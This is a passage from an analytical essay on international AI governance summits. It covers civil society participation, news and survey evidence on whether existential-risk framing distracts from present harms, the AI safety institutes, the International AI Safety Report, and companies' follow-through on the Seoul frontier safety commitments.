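The participants found broad agreement on the principles of AI governance but little progress in turning them into enforceable rules, risk assessments and accountability. They also concluded that people from the Global South should help set agendas as well as attend. The programme covered privacy and discrimination as well as the safety of AI agents. These two causes had competed for space at earlier summits, but there was no obvious conflict between them at this one.

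GNI also reported some influence. Its staff had worked with the Indian government for almost a year before the summit, and it thinks this contributed to the government's openness to outside groups. It also says it helped shape, through two expert groups, the voluntary commitments on multilingual AI that companies made at the summit. GNI had a reason to claim success, and the companies may have planned to improve their models in more languages anyway. If the claim is true, civil society did affect an outcome, but through work done months before the summit and on a subject that suited both the host and the companies.

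Hickok and colleagues, who work for the same two organisations, were less satisfied in public. They wrote that the government had given civil society a place rather than negotiated one with it.

In July 2026 more than 30 organisations, including GNI, made a similar complaint to ITU about its new AI for Good Global Commission. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they pointed to an apparent lack of civil society and academic members and asked for a meaningful role in the commission itself. They wrote that organisers too often let them comment only "after priorities have already been established". They also praised the UN Global Dialogue, which met that week in the same building, for trying to include them, so their complaint was not about all the AI meetings in Geneva.

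### Side events

People who could not get into a summit, or did not like its agenda, often held their own events. The day before the Bletchley Park summit, Connected by Data ran a workshop in London to write an alternative programme. *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023) records that participants began by assuming that much of the important work happens before a summit. They were right, so their workshop came far too late to change anything at Bletchley Park.

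That workshop ran alongside the AI Fringe, a week of public events on AI's wider effects. Both companies and campaigners took part in the Fringe, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which attended the summit, helped to edit the Fringe's report. A citizens' jury, the People's Panel on AI, followed the Fringe, reviewed the summit's results and recommended a system of governance "that places citizens at the heart of decision making".

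The Fringe returned to London for half a day to mark the Seoul summit. At the event, a speaker from the Open Data Institute (2024) complained that outside groups still had to organise themselves if they wanted governments to hear civil society.

Organisers of later side events had closer links to the summits. India, for example, recognised the GNI convening as an official satellite event. Alanoca and Okolo also list AI Safety Connect and a symposium on public participation in AI research, and observe that such events have become more established venues for both safety and ethics specialists as the main programmes have narrowed. The specialists get a better discussion at these events, but hosts may also find it easier to leave them out of the main programme.

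Access Now held a one-hour counter-event to the AI for Good summit, called *Not AI for Good*, about the UN's partnerships with technology companies involved in armed conflict. Birhane and Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity both spoke at it, so at least one government was willing to discuss the subject outside the summit.

### A lopsided pattern

Advocates of both causes have reported that organisers pushed them aside. Safety researchers had little reason to complain at Bletchley Park, where their subject was the main one, but began to complain in Paris. People concerned with present harms complained at Bletchley Park, Paris, New Delhi and AI for Good. Their list of harms is much longer, so any programme will omit some of it, and they include many organisations that regularly publish statements as part of their work. Even so, they have a stronger case than the safety researchers for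 blaming the format of the summits and not just one host's taste.

The complaints also count against the idea that companies always want the same agenda. In 2023, critics suspected companies of drawing attention to distant catastrophes to avoid regulation, and by 2026 they suspected companies of promoting adoption and investment for the same reason. Both suspicions could be correct, since companies differ and their interests change. But if corporate influence can explain any agenda, the theory is hard to test. The simpler explanation is that each host chose the subjects it cared about, and people who worked on other subjects felt left out.

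None of this shows how ministers' priorities changed. Ministers can hear about a subject without its usual advocates, as they did when a demonstration at Bletchley Park covered bias. Advocates can also reach ministers without affecting the text, as Kak did.

### Who publishes an account

The people who publish accounts of summits are not representative of those who attend. Campaigners and think-tank researchers write articles as part of their work, and feeling excluded gives them a stronger subject than a useful session does. An official from a small country who learned something in a closed session will probably report it only in an internal memo. Organisers and companies also publish accounts, but mostly to announce success.

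Some critics may choose not to attend. A month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether groups like theirs should "even engage", given how much they could achieve in national and local campaigns. If the most sceptical people stay away, participants' accounts will make a summit look better than those people would have judged it. These accounts also exclude people who could not get a visa or afford the flight, who might have had the strongest complaints about access.

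The accounts are also not fully independent, because some of the same people and organisations contributed to more than one. Nelson and Okolo commented on both Bletchley Park and New Delhi. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology signed both the 2023 joint statement at Bletchley Park and the 2026 letter to ITU. Ten critical documents may therefore represent the experience of a few dozen people, most of whom already knew one another.

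Remarks that go against a witness's own argument deserve more weight. Martin defended the Bletchley Park summit but acknowledged that too few people were there. Nelson criticised the New Delhi summit but welcomed its open admission, and Kak praised the Bletchley Park testing commitments before warning about the companies that made them. Birhane told the audience that letting her speak was "a good start", about an hour after ITU had tried to withdraw her keynote.

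## What news studies and survey experiments found

Most of the public learns about AI risks from the news. Researchers have counted which risks news outlets report and shown people headlines to see what worries them afterwards. Their results are relevant to one of the main criticisms of the Bletchley Park summit, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms.

### Which AI risks the news covered

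In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from national news sites in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They started with about 1.2 million links, but filters, paywalls and dead pages left them with 42,853 articles. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to summarise each effect.

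Two of the researchers classified 1,060 of the effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o classified the rest less reliably, so the researchers reported only the six of their 12 categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that people found. An article could count in more than one category.

| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election deception |
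| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, instructions for biological weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

About one article in 14 mentioned extinction or loss of control. Catastrophic risk also includes biological weapons, which fall under content safety here. But even if every content safety article had been about weapons, the two categories together would reach only 15.5%. Some cyberattacks may be missing because they belong in a category the researchers dropped. The researchers also dropped the category for concentration of power, so the ranking leaves out one of the campaigners' main concerns.

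The risks ranked in a similar order in every region. Existential risks appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% of articles) and least often in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and mentioned environmental risks much less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The sample has no articles from Latin America, and its English-language sites are a poor guide to what most people in France or South Korea read.

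The same researchers looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted 12,385 articles into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones much better this time. But the articles came from the same database and months as the larger study, so the two studies mostly sort similar coverage in different ways and do not independently confirm each other. The table shows the four categories most relevant to the summits.

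| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

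These figures are weak evidence that summits shape news coverage. The UK made misuse one of its two main subjects at Bletchley Park, and malicious use was the largest category in British coverage. But Australia, which has not hosted a summit, had a slightly higher share for malicious use. India had the lowest share for discrimination and later hosted a summit whose declaration did not mention bias. All the Indian articles appeared at least 15 months before that summit, so it cannot have influenced them. If the two are connected, something in Indian politics or journalism probably influenced both.

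Outlets that covered the same risk also framed it very differently. In the United States, 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives. The left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Two ministers who both say their country's press is worried about AI bias could therefore have quite different laws in mind.

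Experts rank the risks differently from the news. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. They also put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm (for example, over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses) above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Fewer than 2% of the news articles covered environmental harm. Journalists mostly report what has happened and the experts were forecasting, so neither ranking shows that the other is wrong, and a summit host can cite one or the other to justify almost any theme.

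### The missing count around a summit

The articles in both news studies span the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, but Allaham and colleagues pooled the articles from all 34 months, so their results cannot show whether coverage changed around either summit. No published study appears to have measured news coverage, search interest or parliamentary questions before and after an AI summit.

Comparing news coverage before and after a summit would not be hard, since researchers have done the same for a product. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with coverage from the period after it. The average number of articles in its sample rose from 132 a month to 842. A study of a two-day summit would have to separate the summit's effect from changes of that size.

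The closest work on search interest concerns the spring of 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in AI development and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, used Google data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated with present harms. Ten showed no clear effect. Searches for copyright and AI ethics seemed to fall, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender seemed to rise. The estimates hold only if no hidden cause drove both kinds of search, and Grunewald concedes that there probably was one. Grunewald works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the side that worries about existential risk.

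Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion articles about AI that Swedish newspapers had published by 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. From 2022 onwards the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, even though warnings of extinction were by then getting wide coverage. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument implies, but 74 articles from one country are weak evidence.

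### Companies in the news before the summits

Technology companies featured heavily in AI news well before the Bletchley Park summit. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles in six British outlets over eight months were about new industry products, announcements and other initiatives. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government sources. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, five years before his conversation with Sunak.

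Later research gives a more mixed picture. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. It found less straightforward hype than critics had assumed, and more stories in which governments, companies and citizens struggle over a technology presented as inevitable. João Magalhães, one of the two researchers, thinks this sense of inevitability also serves big technology companies. Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* found that digital companies and the government strongly influenced the discussion in the French press and on social media between 2012 and 2022, though other groups did put forward different views.

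These studies cover different newspapers and use different methods, so they do not show that coverage became more critical over time. They do suggest that journalists were already reporting on AI through products and executives before the summits, and that the headlines about robots in Geneva and Musk in London continued this habit.

### Three experiments on distraction

Article counts do not measure how readers respond to the articles. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

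Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, which correspond to what critics of the summits call present harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

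The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and happened to fall on the day the Seoul summit opened. The third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. They then worried that people were confusing how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third.

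The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the average answer, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

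| Question | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause existential harm? | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Can AI cause existential harm? | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Can AI cause immediate harm? | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| How likely is immediate harm? | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious would immediate harm be? | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

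Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the reading had also distracted them from immediate harm, the effects on their views of immediate harm should be negative. Six of the seven effects were positive, though most of those were too small to distinguish from zero. The other was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

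Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Fears that the public had forgotten about bias and job losses were evidently exaggerated, at least among paid survey participants from the United States and Britain.

The experiments have limits. Participants read only five headlines, far less than a week of summit coverage, and the researchers measured opinions immediately, so they could not detect a slow loss of interest. The control group read nothing about AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the rise in concern about immediate harm in the first experiment came from the existential theme or from thinking about AI at all. Most importantly for summits, participants rated each risk separately, so they could score both highly without having to choose between them. Hoes was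 suitably cautious in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that talk of long-term risks does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

### Other tests of framing

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which campaign messages about AI move people, which is a different question from whether one worry displaces another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue from tests on 1,063 people that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern more than messages about extinction. They work for a think tank and for organisations that run communication campaigns, so they have practical experience but also an interest in finding a message that works. If they are right, a summit host who wanted to frighten the public into supporting strict rules would do better to feature job losses than rogue superintelligence.

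A live event may have a stronger effect than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster if companies developed it largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

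The change depended on how much people already knew. The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among those who had heard little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts, although only two of them changed their answers. If ministers and officials react in the same way, an event would have most influence on governments that are new to a risk. The UK chose guests for Bletchley Park who had already thought about frontier AI, and this evidence suggests they were the least likely to change their minds.

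One of the two researchers was also the speaker, about half of those present are missing from the comparison, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. The study had no control group. The survey also included no question about present harms, so it could not show whether anyone had come to give them lower priority.

In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk were more in favour of regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. The study also included an experiment, but it varied the features of the proposed rules, not the description of the risk, so the link between perceived risk and support for regulation is only a correlation. Seeing AI as dangerous may lead people to want rules, or a distrust of new technology may make people more likely both to see AI as dangerous and to want rules.

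### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually state the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote it as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate the policy debate and call for self-regulation;
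- companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- political leaders concentrate on laws for future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. It follows logically that the talk does distract, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues reject both premises. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have dominated debates about many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 because of biased and inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies still worry about present harms when those harms threaten their brands. That year, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic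 risk. Against the second premise, they argue that attention is not always fixed, and that rules against one kind of risk can help with another.

They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would not reduce that risk at all.

Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but most of these replies are sound on their merits. The reply about executives is weaker when applied to the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk with Sunak in May 2023 and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. He announced one the next month. Executives who warned of extinction thus had access to the prime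 minister just before he made the decision. They might have had that access anyway because of the companies they ran, and a House of Lords committee had raised the idea of a summit in 2018. Still, the episode is closer to what critics describe than anything that happened in California.

Both critics of the industry and its own executives have called the discussion of extinction a distraction. Grunewald's examples from 2023 include Nick Clegg of Meta and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, alongside Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Executives whose companies would face stricter rules for frontier models had their own reason to make this argument.

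### Why governments may differ from readers

Buolamwini's version of the argument was mainly about institutions. She objected that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". An online experiment with the public cannot refute that, because a person can worry about both biased loan decisions and engineered pandemics, whereas ministers have limited time and regulators have limited budgets.

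At Bletchley Park, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald accepts this as some evidence of crowding out, but argues that international meetings have good reason to focus on global dangers, just as environmental summits discuss the climate more than litter. Swoboda and colleagues make almost the same comparison. The comparison may justify the choice of subjects, but it does not rule out that other subjects lost attention as a result.

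Present harms can get a smaller share of governments' attention after a summit without losing time, if the summit increases the total time governments spend on AI. Suppose a minister spends ten hours a month on AI, eight of them on present harms, and a summit on catastrophic risk raises the total to 20 hours. If nine of those hours go to present harms, their share falls from 80% to 45%, but they gain an hour. If only six do, they lose two hours, even though the minister spends twice as much time on AI. Critics tend to cite shares and defenders tend to cite totals, so both can be right.

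Funding followed a similar pattern. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. On the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, these are private funders, and foundations often step in where they think governments are doing too little, so their grants do not show that public funding for such work was safe.

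In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price accepts that time and money are limited but concludes that people should manage the different risks together, because narrow specialisation is inefficient. This is good advice for a research programme but less help to an organiser who has to choose between two subjects for one free slot.

The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*. The warning does not prove that anyone was distracted, and it may have made distraction less likely.

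American evidence suggests that public worry about present harms may not keep governments interested in them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied how policymakers and others discussed AI in economic, geopolitical and ethical terms. Public discussion influenced policymakers only when it was about the economy, and had no special influence on their attention to ethics. Voters could therefore remain as worried about bias as Hoes and Gilardi found them while their representatives turned to other issues.

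In the best experiment on officials themselves, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some received a story about AI, some received expert information and others only a description of the organisation. Stories engaged the legislators as well as expert information did. In a 2024 article for the LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, the researchers added that messages about ethical harm worked as well as messages about economic competition, in both parties. These results support the view that a vivid demonstration can get an official's attention. But the experiment did not involve a summit, the emails did not set catastrophic risk against present harms, and engaging with an email takes a legislator's office very little effort.

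### How to test officials

A study of officials would have to make them choose between risks. Researchers could ask each official to divide 100 points of staff time among the risks, so that giving more to loss of control would leave less for the others. They would ask before the host announced its theme, just after the summit, and six months later, and would put the same questions to officials in similar jobs who did not attend. Such people do answer surveys, as 129 American state legislators from 44 states did for Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*.

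The main difficulty is that few people attend a summit. A common rule of thumb is that comparing two groups requires about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If officials' answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1, detecting the quarter-point shift that Hoes and Gilardi found would require 16 × (1 ÷ 0.25)² = 256 officials in each group. The whole Bletchley Park summit had about 100 participants. Questioning the same people repeatedly would reduce the number needed, but a survey at a small summit could still detect only a large change in opinion.

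Researchers could avoid this problem by studying agendas instead of opinions. Ministers' published diaries, committee timetables and budgets cover every month, not just the week of a summit. Researchers could also randomly assign half the delegates to see a demonstration of bias on the first morning and the other half to see one of loss of control. Any difference in what the two groups raised that afternoon would be due to the demonstration. The host would have to consent, and might refuse if it had chosen its theme carefully and did not want to find that the order of two presentations mattered as much.

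## What followed, and whether the summits caused it

Nobody has run such an experiment on delegates, so the evidence has to come from what happened after the summits. Governments founded institutes, scientists wrote reports, and companies made promises that outsiders could check. In each case, it is hard to estimate what would have happened without the summit.

### The American executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the order required American developers to report their training runs and safety tests to the government for systems more advanced than any that then existed. It also dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

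The summit is unlikely to have caused such a broad order, since the British had chosen a much narrower subject and the White House had already obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies in July. At most, the summit affected which week the order was signed, because the administration would not have wanted to arrive in Britain with less to announce than its host. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so any help the summit gave it did not last.

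### The safety institutes

Britain would probably have set up a body like its AI Safety Institute even without a summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, with £100 million, to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI and to spread the use of reliable models. In June, Sunak announced the summit, and the government turned the taskforce towards safety and gave it a new head, Ian Hogarth. Both decisions probably came from the same change of mind, which followed the release of ChatGPT and Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies.

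The case for the summit's influence is stronger abroad. Kamala Harris announced the American institute in her London speech on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, and Japan founded one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares these institutes with similar bodies elsewhere. The table combines the paper's figures with what each government already had or planned.

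| Body | Funding | Earlier origin |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million | Taskforce announced in April 2023 |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/2025 | Announced during the Bletchley Park summit |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Japan had led the G7's work on AI in 2023 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | The EU began designing an institution for AI in 2021 |
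| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up | An existing centre, funded in 2022 and given the new role in May 2024 |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million | Money announced in April 2024, before the Seoul summit |

The British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government that tested advanced models but had no power to regulate them. Three governments with different legal systems would be unlikely to settle on this unusual design independently within four months. Araujo and colleagues conclude that the British preparations for the summit heavily influenced all three institutes, although they do not try to explain why such institutes emerged. The EU AI Office is different because it enforces a law that the EU would have passed anyway.

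A summit was also a natural place to agree on a network of institutes, because a network required several governments to take part. Leaders at the Seoul summit supported one, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

Araujo and colleagues report critics' concerns that the institutes might neglect fairness, bias and national competitiveness. The institutes' focus is some of the best evidence that a host's choice of risks can last. The UK chose misuse and loss of control for a two-day meeting, and dozens of civil servants were still working on them a year later.

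### New names for the institutes

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department replaced the American institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international network of these institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that each of these changes had a cause independent of the Paris summit. The new American administration, for example, disliked the previous one's AI policy and would have changed course without the summit. They nevertheless see a common direction, in which checking models for catastrophic risk before release stopped being "the dominant public frame".

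That is fair as a description of the names, but the work changed less. The British government said the renamed institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These statements suggest that the renaming moved attention further from present harms but left much of the work on catastrophic risk in place. Seth and Sankarapu themselves record that the British institute and several private testers gained more access to unreleased models over the same period. The new names were a poor guide to the governments' priorities, and the same caution applies to the names of summits.

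### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

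The International AI Safety Report is probably the result that depended most on a summit. Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had called for an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel in the Financial Times two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. In two days at the summit, the report was commissioned, its secretariat was funded and rival governments agreed to nominate experts. The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, nearly two years later and with a wider remit. Without the Bletchley Park summit, that panel would probably have been the first such effort.

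The report has since narrowed in scope, while the summit series that created it has broadened its themes. The first full edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the second edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. The British government had proposed the same division of labour in 2023.

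Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword to the report that "safety and security remain critical priorities", in the same month that the New Delhi declaration avoided the word "safety". India was evidently willing to call safety a priority in one document and leave it out of the other, which had to suit 90 other signatories. The report lists China among the countries that nominated experts, but not the United States.

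The report's effect on policy is hard to measure because it makes no recommendations. A ministry could have changed its mind after reading it without adopting any phrase or proposal that a researcher could trace back to the report.

### Who kept the promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would treat as intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do if a model came too close to posing them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies were to release details of their thresholds before the summit in France. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows names added as late as 7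 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

Twelve of the 20 have published a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version, so readers can compare the first ones with the summit dates.

| Company | First framework | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley Park |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Six weeks after Bletchley Park |
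| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Four weeks after Seoul |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Six weeks after Seoul |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | One week before Paris |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Four days before Paris |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Two days before Paris |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | One day before Paris |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Opening day in Paris |
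| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Second day in Paris |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | Six days after Paris |

Eight signatories had not published the frontier safety policy they had promised by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on devices. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) rightly notes that the failure was not specific to China. Mistral is French, and France's president was hosting the summit when the promise fell due.

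Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the regulator a framework, so it may have written one that it has not published.

Some of the companies that published did so late or incompletely. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the promise. xAI had produced only a draft. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the company then missed its own 10 May deadline for a final version. xAI published one in August.

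### Whether the deadline mattered

Sceptics can point out that the companies in Seoul largely promised what the leading ones already did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the summit, so it cannot be credited with those. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the Seoul commitments drew on the three companies' existing documents.

The dates of the others are much harder to explain without it. Five companies published frameworks in the 503 days from Anthropic's first one to Meta's, or about one every 100 days. At that pace, even one in a given fortnight was unlikely, but seven appeared in the 15 days from 3 to 17 February 2025. No new companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies in March 2025, METR counted the same 12 that December, and Zhu found no others by September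 2026.

This is about as clear as evidence of a deadline's effect gets, and it fits Kingdon's account of a policy window, since METR's proposal already existed. It also counts slightly against the view that a host's theme decides everything. The French organisers left safety frameworks out of their programme, but the deadline inherited from Seoul still led seven companies to publish them. The eight that published nothing faced no obvious consequences, and a more interested host might have embarrassed some of them into publishing.

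For a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, the Seoul promise may have brought publication of a framework forward by only about 11 months. California now requires large developers to publish one, under a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, and the EU code requires developers to give one to the regulator. Neither requirement depended on the Seoul summit. EU legislators had already agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, and a Californian senator introduced the state's first bill of this kind in February 2024, before vetoes and amendments produced the present law. The promise may have a larger lasting effect on a company such as G42, in Abu Dhabi, which neither set of rules clearly covers.

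Defenders of the summit can reasonably answer that the Seoul promise might have made California's law requiring frameworks easier to pass, although nobody has shown that it did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. A California legislator who wanted to require frameworks in 2025 could point to 12 existing ones.

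Companies have started to cite the law, rather than their summit promises, as the reason for their frameworks. xAI (2025) states near the top of its December framework that the document complies with California's act.

### What the frameworks contain

It is easy to verify that a company has published a framework, but the framework may be weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

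These marks are severe partly because the researchers compared AI companies with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Several of the researchers worked at SaferAI, Siméon Campos's ratings organisation. The researchers also assessed only what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Vagueness is still a real failing in a promise, and Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied to decisions as important as pausing development. Several companies also measured their own risk relative to their competitors'. If all of them did that, standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment.

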